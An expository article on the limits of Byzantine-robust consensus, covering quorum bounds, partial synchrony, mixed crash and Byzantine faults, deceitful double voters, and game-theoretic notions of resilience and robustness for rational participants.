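# Limits on Byzantine-robust consensus when some participants are rational and may withhold messages

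## Consensus, faults and message delays

A consensus protocol is a set of rules that lets several computers agree on one value even though some of them may fail. A distributed database needs one to decide whether to record or discard a transaction, and a blockchain needs one to determine which payments happened and in what order. In most of these protocols, participants send each other votes for a value, and each participant decides on a value once it has collected enough matching votes. The required number of matching votes is the quorum, q. If q is too small, a few dishonest participants can lead two parts of the group to different decisions, while if it is too large, a few participants can prevent any decision by withholding their votes.

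Classical theory divides participants into correct and faulty ones. Many real systems also have participants who follow the rules only while it benefits them. Some of them can gain by withholding a vote, and other participants can't distinguish a withheld vote from one that a crashed computer never sent or a slow network has not yet delivered. Researchers have responded with new protocols and with proofs that no protocol can work. These proofs depend heavily on assumptions about what each participant may do and when messages arrive.

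### What the players have to achieve

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its best-known form. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must either all attack or all retreat, while traitors among the generals try to divide them.

In this example, ten players (n = 10) each start with a value, A or B. Each must eventually decide on A or B and cannot change that decision. Consensus requires agreement (no two honest players decide differently), validity (if all players start with the same value, they decide on that value) and termination (every honest player eventually decides).

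Agreement can fail even when nine of ten players follow the protocol. Suppose each player sends its vote to every other and decides by the majority of the ten votes, with ties going to B. Players 1 to 5 hold A, players 6 to 9 hold B, and player 10 cheats by sending A to the first five and B to the other four. The first five count six votes to four for A and decide A, while the other four count five to five and decide B.

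Validity rules out a protocol in which every player always decides B, whatever the votes. The players in such a protocol would always agree and finish, but they would decide B even if all ten of them held A. Researchers differ on how strong a validity condition to require. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, distinguishes a strong version, which must hold even when some players are faulty, from a weak one, which applies only when no players are faulty.

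A single power cut can prevent termination. If the rule is to wait for all ten votes and player 10's machine goes down before voting, the other nine wait forever. Deciding after nine votes avoids this, but it can break agreement even when nobody cheats. If five honest players hold A and five hold B, a player that misses one of the A votes counts five to four for B, while a player that misses a B vote counts five to four for A. Real protocols need several rounds of voting to get around this problem.

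Agreement is the safety property of a consensus protocol, and termination is its liveness property. Agreement is permanently violated as soon as two players decide differently, for example when player 1 has decided A and player 6 decides B. Termination has no definite moment of failure, because the players may still decide however long they have waited. To identify the players responsible for a stall, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, had to replace the requirement that players "eventually" decide with a deadline.

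### From one decision to a ledger

A payment system must decide on one batch of transactions after another, and all players must keep them in the same order because a payment's validity depends on the payments before it. This repeated form of consensus is called atomic broadcast, and each player's ordered log is its copy of the replicated ledger. For atomic broadcast, safety means, in Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's definition, that for any two honest players at any two moments, one player's log is the same as the other's or is the beginning of it. A player may therefore lag behind others as long as its log doesn't conflict with theirs. If the fortieth entry in player 1's log sends a coin to one shop, and the fortieth entry in player 6's log sends the same coin to another, the ledger has forked, and both shops may already have handed over the goods.

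Liveness in the same definition means that every transaction which all honest players have received ends up in all their logs. This rules out censorship, where the ledger keeps growing but some customer's transactions never get in. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) instead treats censorship resistance as an additional property, and its liveness condition is that a block (a batch of transactions) which one honest player outputs eventually reaches all honest players. Read literally, this condition holds even if nobody ever outputs anything, though the paper's proofs clearly treat a standstill as a liveness failure.

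### Four kinds of player

An honest player follows the protocol regardless of its payoff. A crashed player follows the protocol correctly until some moment, then stops permanently. A Byzantine player may do anything, including sending contradictory or meaningless messages, coordinating with other Byzantine players, or sending nothing. Because a Byzantine player may behave exactly like a crashed one, a protocol that tolerates t Byzantine players also tolerates t crashes.

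Earlier models divided machines into correct and faulty. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) found this division inadequate while building a backup service in which people store copies of one another's files. Byzantine fault tolerance needs a cap on the number of faulty machines, and no such cap is believable where every participant may cheat to save disk space or bandwidth. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, they added a rational player, which departs from the protocol only when this raises its own payoff and follows the protocol in a tie.

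The line between rational and Byzantine participants depends on what the modeller counts as payoff. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) points out that Byzantine and honest players could also be maximising something. The label "rational" covers only those who maximise their direct payoff from the game. A participant who sabotages a ledger for reasons the model leaves out is therefore classed as Byzantine, but would be classed as rational if the payoff included those reasons.

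Researchers also disagree about collusion. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational players act alone and count any that collude as Byzantine. Srivastava and Gujar let rational players conspire with each other and with Byzantine players, which makes the adversary much stronger.

A system of n players has t Byzantine, k rational, c crashed and h honest players, with t + k + c + h = n. A protocol's designers don't know these numbers, so they choose a design bound t0, the largest number of Byzantine players the protocol should tolerate when everyone else follows it, and hope that t ≤ t0. With ten players, t0 is usually 3, because the standard protocols work only if fewer than a third of the players are Byzantine.

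### Slow or dead?

How a player should treat a missing vote depends on what it knows about the network. In a synchronous network, everyone knows an upper bound, Δ, on delivery time. If Δ is two seconds and player 10 had to vote at noon, a player that has received no vote from player 10 by two seconds past noon knows that none was sent. Lamport and colleagues explicitly assume in their first solution that the absence of a message can be detected. A traitor who sends no order then achieves little, because the lieutenants default to "retreat".

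In an asynchronous network every message arrives eventually but nobody can bound the delay. Silence then tells the receiver nothing.

In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee termination in an asynchronous network if even one player may crash. (In a deterministic protocol, a player's state and the message it receives determine its next step, with no randomness.) The result holds even when no player is Byzantine, the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and there are only two values to choose from. It also holds for a weak form of consensus, in which termination requires only that some player decides and validity requires only that both values be possible outcomes. Every deterministic protocol that satisfies agreement and this validity condition has some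 run, with at most one crash, in which no player ever decides.

The players in this model have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs, and they cannot tell a player that has stopped from one that is running very slowly. If nine of ten players have only their own nine votes, they may wait forever for a tenth player that has stopped, but if they decide without it, it may still be running and have a vote that would change the result.

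The theorem shows that a bad run exists, but not that bad runs are common. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may well be solvable in practice, and suggested either more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as termination with probability 1. They also showed that the impossibility depends on players being able to crash during the run. If some players are dead from the start and nobody dies later, a protocol exists that always reaches a decision as long as a strict majority is alive, which means at least six of ten players.

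A protocol that assumes synchrony needs a bound Δ on message delays. Dwork and colleagues explain that if Δ is too low, messages miss the deadline and honest players soon count as faulty, so the agreement condition no longer protects them. According to Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, a typical round trip across the internet takes hundreds of milliseconds, but outages can last for hours. A synchronous protocol with a Δ large enough to cover outages may need hours to confirm a payment even when the network is working normally.

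Partial synchrony is a compromise between synchrony and asynchrony. In the version that most later work uses, messages may take arbitrarily long until the global stabilisation time, which no player knows, and the bound Δ holds from then on. The bound only has to hold long enough for the players to finish. In the other version, a bound always holds, but nobody knows how large it is.

Dwork and colleagues show that liveness depends on timing but safety does not. A protocol that is safe in every partially synchronous run is also safe in a fully asynchronous network, because a disagreement would have to occur at some finite moment, and for all the players know the network could have stabilised just after it. The players can count on liveness only once the network stabilises. This escapes the 1985 theorem with a limitation that engineers could accept. DISC's prize citation, *The 2007 Edsger W.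 Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credited their paper with having given practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". Partial synchrony has been the usual setting for consensus protocols ever since, and in this setting a player's silence may be due to network delay.

### Silence and double voting

A player can break the rules of a vote in two main ways. It can stay silent by sending no vote, or it can double vote by voting for two conflicting values in the same step. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, make the same distinction more generally, between omission faults (failing to send what a correct machine would send) and commission faults (sending what a correct machine would not send). The two kinds of fault leave different evidence.

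That evidence rests on digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The players know each other's public keys from the start, so a signed vote shows who cast it even if other players relayed it. Dwork and colleagues proved that, under partial synchrony, signatures do not increase the number of Byzantine players a protocol can tolerate. Here, signatures are useful afterwards to identify who cheated.

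Suppose player 10 signs a vote for A in round 7 and sends it to players 1 to 5, but also signs a vote for B in the same round and sends it to players 6 to 9. As soon as players 5 and 6 compare what they received, they have proof of fraud, because they hold two conflicting messages signed by the same player. This proof can convince people who were not there, requires no assumption about the network, and remains valid over time. Aiyer and colleagues call such a pair of messages "a signed confession".

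Suppose player 1 complains that it has received nothing from player 10. Player 10 may have withheld its vote or crashed, the vote may still be on its way, or player 1 may have received it and be lying. Signatures don't help, because there is no message to carry one. Aiyer and colleagues describe this as a case of "he said/she said". Synchrony lets player 1 rule out a late message, but an outsider still has only player 1's word.

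Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that correct machines can detect both kinds of fault, including silence, even in an asynchronous system. But their definition of detection is weak, because it allows a detector to accuse a correct machine repeatedly as long as it also keeps withdrawing the accusation. This may be good enough for deciding which computer to repair, but it is a poor basis for fining a participant.

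Many blockchains enforce their rules by taking money from players that break them. Each player locks up a deposit before it may vote, and anyone who presents a proof of fraud against a player triggers slashing, the confiscation of some or all of that deposit. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) describes a voting protocol designed for the Ethereum blockchain, in which a player that breaks a voting rule loses its entire deposit. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes a version in which anyone may submit the two offending votes and collect 4% of the cheat's deposit. The signatures on the votes are sufficient evidence, even on a branch of the ledger that contains neither vote.

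Ethereum penalizes silence much more lightly. The Ethereum Foundation's *validated staking on eth2 1 incentives* (2020) told validators, the players who post deposits and vote, that they would be slashed for provably destructive acts such as double voting but not for going offline. Offline validators still lose money, because Ethereum's documentation, in *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three votes that a validator is expected to cast. A validator that misses either of two of them is fined the amount it would have earned by casting it, while one that misses the third only forgoes the reward.

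## Why a quorum can be neither too small nor too large

A quorum must be small enough to reach when some players stay silent, but large enough that double voting cannot produce quorums for two conflicting decisions. Counting the votes shows that a quorum can meet both requirements only if fewer than a third of the players are Byzantine.

### The upper and lower limits

Suppose the designers want to tolerate t0 Byzantine players. All t0 of them may stay silent, in which case only n − t0 votes ever arrive. Under partial synchrony the honest players can't tell whether the missing votes are late or will never come, so a protocol that insists on more than n − t0 votes may wait forever. Liveness therefore requires

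q ≤ n − t0.

With ten players and t0 = 3, q can be at most 7.

The quorum must be large enough to prevent a fork when the network splits. Suppose the network delays all messages between two groups of honest players, while the Byzantine players can reach both groups. One group votes for A and the other for B. The Byzantine players send votes for A to the first group and votes for B to the second. If both groups reach the quorum, the protocol forks.

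For that to happen, q players must have voted for A and q players for B. That makes 2q votes from only n players, so at least 2q − n players voted twice, which honest players never do. A fork is therefore impossible if 2q − n is larger than the number of Byzantine players, and safety requires

2q − n > t0.

A smaller quorum can break agreement. With ten players, t0 = 3 and q = 6, the seven honest players might split into a group of three that votes for A and a group of four that votes for B. If the three Byzantine players send votes for A to the first group and votes for B to the second, the first group counts six votes for A and decides A, while the second counts seven for B and decides B.

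Rearranging the safety condition gives q > (n + t0)/2. Since q is a whole number, the permitted range is

⌊(n + t0)/2⌋ + 1 ≤ q ≤ n − t0,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The range is empty unless (n + t0)/2 < n − t0. Doubling both sides gives n + t0 < 2n − 2t0, which simplifies to n > 3t0. Whenever n > 3t0 holds, q = n − t0 satisfies both conditions.

For ten players and t0 = 1, any quorum from 6 to 9 works. For t0 = 2, only 7 or 8 works, and for t0 = 3, only 7 does. For t0 = 4, no quorum works, because it would have to be at least 8 and at most 6.

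This count covers the votes in a single step. A protocol may need several attempts before network conditions allow it to finish, and a decision in one attempt must bind all later ones. Dwork and colleagues achieved this with locks. In their algorithm for unsigned messages, applied to ten players with t0 = 3, a player decides A once seven players have acknowledged that they locked A. At least four of those seven are honest and keep their locks. A later proposal for B needs seven players to report that they find B acceptable, and an honest player with a lock on A won't do so. At most three honest players and three Byzantine ones can therefore support B, one fewer than the seven required.

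### How many players each attack needs

The designers choose t0, but more players than that may misbehave. The number needed to break the protocol depends on the quorum q. At least n − q + 1 players must stay silent to halt it, since that leaves fewer than q votes. A fork requires 2q − n players to vote twice. The remaining 2(n − q) honest players can then split into two groups of n − q, and each group reaches exactly q votes when the double voters are counted.

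| Quorum q (n = 10) | Silent players that halt the protocol, n − q + 1 | Double voters that can fork it, 2q − n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 |

Raising q from 7 to 8 means that a fork takes six double voters instead of four, but three silent players are then enough to halt the protocol. With q = 6, the protocol can keep running with up to four silent players, but two double voters can fork it. Each extra vote in the quorum lowers the number of silent players needed for a halt by one and raises the number of double voters needed for a fork by two. Twice the first number plus the second always equals n + 2, which is 12 here, so no choice of q improves both. At q = 10, two honest players can never decide differently, but one crashed machine halts the protocol. At q = 5, the protocol can fork without any double voters, because five honest players may vote for A and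 five for B. Designers who fear forks more than halts can raise the quorum, as some recent protocols do.

A fork also depends on more conditions than silence does. Silence works without any network disruption, whether the silent players have crashed, want to sabotage the system or, as in Srivastava and Gujar's model, gain from a halt. A fork with the minimum number of double voters works only if the honest players split exactly in half and the network keeps the halves apart for long enough. A fifth double voter makes this a little easier, because at q = 7 the five honest players then only need to split three to two.

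A fork, unlike a halt, also leaves proofs of fraud against at least 2q − n players. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) formally requires that, after any disagreement in its family of consensus protocols, every honest player eventually identify at least 2q − n culprits. At q = 7, 2q − n is four of the ten players.

A large enough coalition can create more than two branches, and in a payment ledger each extra branch lets it spend the same coins once more. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) gives the smallest coalition that can create b branches as (bq − n)/(b − 1), rounded up. For b = 2 this is 2q − n. With ten players and q = 7, three branches require six double voters (11/2, rounded up). Each branch then needs only one honest vote, and four honest players remain, so the same six could create four branches.

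### Why no other protocol escapes the one-third limit

The argument so far covers protocols that compare a vote count with a fixed quorum. Dwork and colleagues proved the same limit for every deterministic protocol under partial synchrony, however it uses messages. Their proof compares three runs that look alike to some of the players.

Suppose a protocol for ten players tolerates four Byzantine ones. Call players 1 to 3 the left group, players 4 to 7 the middle group and players 8 to 10 the right group. No group has more than four members, so the protocol must work even if any one group is entirely Byzantine.

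In the first run everyone starts with A, and the right group is dead from the beginning. The left and middle groups must still decide, since the protocol tolerates three dead players. They must decide A because, for all they know, the right group is alive and honest and its messages are just late, in which case validity requires A.

In the second run, everyone starts with B, the left group is dead, and the middle and right groups decide B.

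In the last run nobody is dead. The honest left group starts with A, the honest right group starts with B, and the middle group is Byzantine. The middle group treats the left group exactly as it did when everyone held A, and the right group exactly as it did when everyone held B. The network delays all messages between left and right. The left group sees what it saw in the first run, so it decides A, and the right group likewise decides B. The protocol has forked, which contradicts the assumption that it tolerates four Byzantine players.

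The players can be split into three groups of at most t each whenever n ≤ 3t (for n = 2 the proof uses two groups instead). The result also holds with only two possible values and with weak validity.

Signatures don't help because the members of the middle group sign both sets of messages with their own keys, so they never have to forge a signature. They don't have to show the left group a message from the right group either, because the right group sent nothing in the run that the middle group is imitating. The left and right groups can prove the fraud once they compare messages, but by then both have decided. They can't wait for each other before deciding, because a group would wait forever if the other really were dead, as in the first two runs.

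### What synchrony changes

The one-third limit predates the theory of partial synchrony and first arose for a different reason. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, assumed a reliable network with negligible delays but no signatures. Each processor had a private value, and all honest processors had to compile the same list of every processor's value, with correct entries for the honest ones. According to a later note on the paper's web page, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

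Three processors can't reach agreement if one of them may be faulty, because a faulty processor C can tell A that C's value is 1 and tell B that it is 2. When A and B compare what they heard, A can't tell whether C lied or B is misreporting C's message, and B has the same problem with A. Lamport and colleagues extended this result to larger numbers by simulation. If nine processors could tolerate three faulty ones, then three processors could each simulate three of the nine and so tolerate one faulty processor, which is impossible.

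The 1980 paper also contains a procedure that works whenever n > 3t0, and both quorum limits appear in its proof. A processor accepts a value if the reports from a set of more than (n + t0)/2 processors all support it. Any two such sets share more than t0 members, so they have an honest member in common and must support the same value. The n − t0 honest processors are enough to form such a set by themselves.

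If C signs its values, A and B can show each other the two signed messages and see that C cheated. Pease and colleagues showed that signatures make their problem solvable for any number of faulty processors. A cheating processor can no longer misquote others, but it can still withhold a message or send it at a disruptive time.

In 1983 Dolev and Strong published a protocol that deals with such timing attacks. A 2019 post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts explains it by starting from a simple version that fails. A leader signs a value and sends it to everyone in round 1, and in round 2 everyone forwards what they received. A dishonest leader can stay silent in round 1 and send its value to only a few players in round 2. Those players accept it but have no time left to pass it on, so the others never learn of it.

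Dolev and Strong solve this by requiring more signatures in each successive round. In round k, a player accepts a value only if k different players have signed it, starting with the leader. It then adds its own signature and forwards the value to everyone. After t + 1 rounds, each player decides on the value it has accepted if there is exactly one, and on a default value otherwise. With six Byzantine players among ten, the protocol runs for seven rounds. A value accepted in the last round carries seven signatures, so at least one is from an honest player, who has already sent the value to everyone.

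The protocol depends on everyone knowing when a round has ended. A player must reject a value that arrives late with too few signatures, but under partial synchrony the network may delay an honest player's message. One honest player might then accept a value that another rejects. Clients who were offline during the run face the same problem. A server can't prove to them when it received a message, so the method fails for them once at least half the servers are Byzantine.

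Tolerance of any number of Byzantine players also applies only to the task of spreading one leader's value. If each player starts with its own value, and the honest players must decide on the value they hold whenever they all hold the same one, then more than half of the players must be honest. Suppose that players 1 to 5 act like honest players who hold A, and players 6 to 10 act like honest players who hold B. If only players 1 to 5 are honest, they must decide A to satisfy validity. If only players 6 to 10 are honest, they must decide B. The messages are the same in both cases and when all ten players are honest, so in that last case the two halves decide differently and agreement fails. An honest majority is enough. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives protocols that tolerate f Byzantine players among 2f + 1 and take ten rounds on average if the attacker has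 to pick its players in advance.

For ten players, the limits for deterministic protocols compare as follows. Most of them come from the summary by Dwork and colleagues.

| Largest number of faulty players among ten | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | any number | 4 | 0 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number for one leader's value; 4 if a unanimous honest group must prevail | 3 | 0 |
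| Byzantine, without signatures | 3 | 3 | 0 |

### Mixing crashes and Byzantine faults

Crashed players are easier to tolerate than Byzantine ones because they never double vote. With c crashes and no Byzantine players, the conditions are q ≤ n − c for liveness and 2q > n for safety, which together give n > 2c. Dwork and colleagues showed that no deterministic protocol does better under partial synchrony. If five of ten players could crash, each half would have to be able to decide without the other. The two halves could then decide differently if no one had crashed but the network delayed all messages between them. The limit is the same for players that keep running but fail to send or receive some of their messages.

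When a system has t Byzantine and c crashed players, all of them may be silent, but only the Byzantine ones can vote twice. The two conditions become

q ≤ n − t − c and 2q − n > t.

A suitable quorum size q exists only if (n + t)/2 < n − t − c, which simplifies to n > 3t + 2c. Each Byzantine player raises this bound on n by three because it can stay silent or double vote, while each crashed player raises it by two.

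With ten players, of whom one is Byzantine and three have crashed, the bound holds narrowly, since 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 is less than 10. Liveness requires q ≤ 6 and safety requires 2q > 11, so q must be 6. If the Byzantine player also stays silent, the six honest players can still decide. If it double votes, a fork would still need a second double voter, because any two quorums of six among ten players share at least two members.

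A system built for three Byzantine players, with q = 7, would halt under the same four faults because only six votes would arrive. Designers who treat every fault as Byzantine would conclude that ten players can't tolerate four faults. The lower quorum of six tolerates four faults if at most one of them is a double voter. The other combinations that ten players can just tolerate are four crashes alone (q = 6), two Byzantine players and one crash (q = 7), and three Byzantine players alone (q = 7).

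The three-run proof also covers mixed faults. The left and right groups, which take turns being silent, can now have up to t + c players each, and the middle group, which double votes, can have up to t. The players can be divided this way whenever n ≤ 3t + 2c and there are enough of them to fill all three groups, so the bound doesn't depend on how a protocol counts its votes.

In *UpRight Cluster Services*, Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009) turned this distinction into two settings that an operator can choose separately. UpRight is a software library that adds Byzantine fault tolerance to existing data-centre services. One setting, u, is the total number of failures the system can survive and still answer requests. The other, r, is the number of those failures that may involve incorrect messages as well as missing ones. Safety holds with up to r such failures and any number of silent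 machines. The system needs 2u + r + 1 machines. Setting u = t + c and r = t again gives n > 3t + 2c.

Ten machines can therefore run with u = 4 and r = 1, as in the worked example above, or with u = 3 and r = 3, the classical arrangement. Clement and colleagues expected settings like the first to suit data centres better, because missing messages are likely to be more common than wrong ones. A system needs five machines to survive two crashes, and with a sixth it can survive two failures even if one of the failed machines sends wrong messages.

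Only u + r + 1 of the machines, or four of those six, have to run the application itself. The rest help order requests, and only this ordering requires overlapping quorums. Fault tolerance still reduces speed. When Clement and colleagues converted ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, its throughput on a workload of 90% reads fell from 15,645 to 10,823 operations per second.

UpRight also counts a machine that crashes and later recovers as faulty only while it is down. If too many machines are down, the system stops. It resumes once enough have recovered, so a halt can end without anyone repairing the record.

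### Double voters who never go silent

Clement and colleagues separated out the players who are only ever silent. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also separated out the players who double vote but otherwise follow the protocol, whom they call "deceitful". They call players "benign" if they never send conflicting messages but may fail in other ways, such as crashing, withholding votes or sending messages that everyone discards. In the formulas below, d is the number of deceitful players and c is the number of all benign players.

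Deceitful players threaten safety just as Byzantine ones do, so the safety condition becomes 2q − n > t + d. If they never threaten liveness, the other condition remains q ≤ n − t − c. Combining the two gives

n > 3t + d + 2c.

This derivation gives the same bound as the paper's main impossibility theorem, which states that no protocol can solve consensus under partial synchrony if n ≤ 3t + d + 2c. The paper's proof takes a bound for deceitful and benign players and adds t to both numbers, without showing why the same Byzantine players may be counted on both sides. They may be counted twice because, in the three-run argument, they can be silent in one run and double vote in another. The outer groups may therefore have t + c members each and the middle group t + d, which add up to 3t + d + 2c. The paper also states the liveness condition inconsistently, once as q ≤ n − t − c and later as q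 < n − t − c. The strict version would rule out quorums that the counting argument allows.

Double voters could also threaten liveness. If they keep sending A to some players and B to others, neither value may ever reach a quorum. Basilic solves this with proofs of fraud. When a player can't finish a step before its timer runs out, it sends all the signed messages it has collected to everyone else. The players compare them, expel anyone who signed conflicting messages, and lower the quorum by one for each expulsion. The safety and liveness conditions still hold, because each expulsion reduces n, q and d by one, which lowers both sides of each condition by one.

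With ten players, none of them Byzantine, Basilic can tolerate three deceitful and three benign players at the same time, since 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 is less than 10. These six faulty players are twice as many as the classical limit allows. The quorum starts at 7. Once the honest players have expelled the three deceitful players, seven players remain and the quorum falls to 4, which the four honest players can reach by themselves.

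The gain comes entirely from the assumption that double voters keep voting. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli defend this assumption for blockchains by pointing to the money at stake. Attackers have used disagreements to steal millions of dollars, while owners of mining machines usually monitor them to keep them earning, which makes outages less likely. This argument depends on participants' motives and fails if some of them profit from an outage. The assumption is also fragile within the model, because a player that double votes and then crashes is neither deceitful nor benign under the paper's definitions. It therefore counts as Byzantine and is weighted three times in the bound instead of once.

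Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also consider a weaker task, eventual consensus, in which players may disagree for a while but must end up agreeing on one value. Their protocols for this task need only n > 2t + d + c. Each quorum must contain an honest player, which requires q > t + d, but two quorums no longer have to share one. A shop that must hand over goods before the players agree would still be exposed to the temporary disagreement.

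## What it means for a protocol to withstand rational players

The limits so far depend on how many players stay silent or vote twice, whatever their reasons. The Basilic protocol also relies on double voters to keep voting because they fear losing money in an outage. Vote counts can't establish whether that fear is strong enough. To test such a claim, researchers model the protocol as a game and compare what each player earns by following it with what they earn by departing from it.

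### From a protocol to a game

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan that sets a player's next action, possibly by coin toss, for anything the player may have seen so far. Each run of the game gives every player a payoff. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) treats a protocol as a recommended strategy and the game as everything the players could do instead. In a vote among ten players, for example, each player can vote for A, vote for B, double vote or stay silent, and the protocol recommends one of these.

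If message delays have no known limit, the game needs another participant to decide them. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018), this participant is a scheduler that takes turns with the players. It chooses which player moves next and which waiting messages that player receives first. The scheduler sees everything that happens, but it must eventually deliver every message and give every active player another turn. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) adapts the idea to partial synchrony by adding a maximum delay that only the scheduler knows.

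Game theorists usually handle uncertainty with probabilities, but network delays are hard to assign probabilities to. Abraham and colleagues therefore require that following the protocol be the best choice against every possible scheduler. A protocol fails this test if players gain by departing from it during an outage, even if following it is their best choice on a fast network.

### Gains for one player and gains for a coalition

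In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while all the others keep theirs. This condition is too weak for consensus. Suppose there are ten players, q = 7, and a fork pays a large reward to everyone who helps cause it. A fork requires four double voters. A player that votes twice alone gains nothing and may lose its deposit, so following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium however large the reward is. But four players who coordinate can still cause the fork and collect the reward.

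Abraham and colleagues introduced k-resilience in 2006 to cover such plans. Write σ for the protocol and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The protocol is k-resilient if

uᵢ(all: σ) ≥ uᵢ(K: τ, others: σ)

for every coalition K of at most k players, every joint plan τ that the coalition could adopt, and every member i of K. For k = 1 this is the same as Nash equilibrium. If forks are the only way to profit, the protocol in the example is 3-resilient but not 4-resilient.

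The inequality must hold for every member, so a departure that benefits one member violates it even if the rest of the coalition loses. Abraham and colleagues chose this strict version because one player may have hijacked the others' machines, threatened them or promised them a share. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) and other later work call this strong k-resilience, and use plain k-resilience for the weaker condition that rules out only departures from which every member gains. The 2007 paper also lets coalition members talk privately during the game, because some equilibria hold only if they can't share what they know.

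### Good and bad equilibria in the same game

A game may have several equilibria, and the recommended protocol may be only one of them. Suppose players 9 and 10 are Byzantine and vote twice, players 1 and 2 are rational, and the other six are honest. With q = 7, a fork happens only if both rational players also vote twice. Each rational player earns 1 from consensus and 3 from a fork. A rational player that votes twice without causing a fork earns 1 but loses a deposit of 3, for a net payoff of −2. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

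| | Player 2 follows the protocol | Player 2 votes twice |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows the protocol | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Player 1 votes twice | −2, 1 | 3, 3 |

If player 2 follows the protocol, player 1 does best to follow it too, for a payoff of 1 rather than −2. If player 2 votes twice, player 1 does best to vote twice as well, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1. Both players following the protocol is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both voting twice and causing a fork. A designer can't predict which of the two will happen from a proof that the protocol is a Nash equilibrium.

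A dominant strategy would remove the doubt. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli say that one strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players and the scheduler do. Neither choice in the table dominates the other. If the system could also take the deposits after a successful fork, the payoff from joint double voting would fall from 3 to 0. Following the protocol would then dominate, because its payoff of 1 is higher than both possible payoffs from double voting, −2 and 0. TRAP instead aims for dominance through a baiting strategy that rewards a conspirator more for exposing the coalition than for staying in it.

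Voting protocols rarely have dominant strategies, because a vote has an effect only when combined with others. If nine players stay silent, the tenth can't produce a quorum by voting, so silence by all ten is also an equilibrium. With a quorum of q = 7, this equilibrium is 6-resilient, since six players who start voting together are still one vote short. The players could be stuck in it even though all of them would prefer a decision.

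### Adding Byzantine players

Resilience assumes that everyone outside the coalition follows the protocol. Abraham and colleagues thought this unrealistic for large systems, where some users almost always respond to incentives in unexpected ways. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, a selfish user had no reason to share anything, and almost 70% of users did share nothing. Yet other users shared so much that the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A designer who doesn't know what such people want can at least require that a few of them can't harm everyone else. A protocol is t-immune if

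uᵢ(T: τ, others: σ) ≥ uᵢ(all: σ)

for every group T of at most t players, everything τ they might do, and every player i outside T. If honest players earn 1 when consensus succeeds and 0 when it fails, this amounts to ordinary Byzantine fault tolerance.

Combining both ideas gives (k,t)-robustness. For every coalition K of at most k players, every separate group T of at most t players, all strategies φ and τ they might use, and every member i of K, it requires

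uᵢ(T: τ, others: σ) ≥ uᵢ(T: τ, K: φ, others: σ).

The coalition K must gain nothing by deviating from the protocol, whatever the Byzantine players do, even if they help it. This condition concerns only the payoffs of K. If k = 0, there is no coalition, so every protocol satisfies the condition. The 2006 paper nevertheless equates (0,t)-robustness with t-immunity. The 2007 paper resolves this inconsistency by also requiring t-immunity.

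With ten players and q = 7, a fork needs four players to vote twice, and Byzantine players count towards the four. If rational players gain from a fork, the protocol is therefore (k,t)-robust only while k + t ≤ 3. A rational player is then as dangerous as a Byzantine one, and a protocol can tolerate more rational players only if it gives them a reason not to vote twice.

Robustness is a demanding standard because it must hold separately for each thing the Byzantine players might do, as if the rational players knew in advance which machines would fail. Clement, Napper and colleagues prove in *A Theory of BAR Games* that no protocol is robust for k, t > 0 if sending messages lowers the sender's utility, at least one message is necessary and any player may crash. This is because a sender does better by not sending messages to a crashed player.

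They work instead with the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model of Aiyer and colleagues, in which "altruistic" means honest. Rational players in this model don't know who is Byzantine, so they need some expectation of what Byzantine players will do. Clement and colleagues assume that they expect the worst. A rational player values a set of strategies σ at

min uᵢ(T: τ, others: σ),

the lowest payoff that any group T of at most t Byzantine players could leave it with. The protocol must be a Nash equilibrium for these worst-case values.

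This condition is easier to satisfy than robustness but gives less protection. Suppose a player earns 5 more by departing from the protocol in every situation except the worst one, where departing makes no difference. The worst-case value is the same either way, so the protocol passes the test, but a less pessimistic player would depart from it. The test also covers only players who depart alone. Clement and colleagues' framework allows other expectations, such as an average over possible failures, but someone has to supply the probabilities of those failures.

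### Threats

One way to make rational players refuse is to threaten them. In the 2006 definition, ρ is a (k,t)-punishment strategy if

uᵢ(T: τ, others: σ) > uᵢ(T: τ, K: φ, P: ρ, others: σ)

for every member i of K, where K and T are as before and P is any separate group of more than t players. Once t + 1 players carry out the threat, every member of the coalition is worse off than if it had followed the protocol. The 2007 paper demands less of a threat, which only has to work when everyone outside the coalition carries it out.

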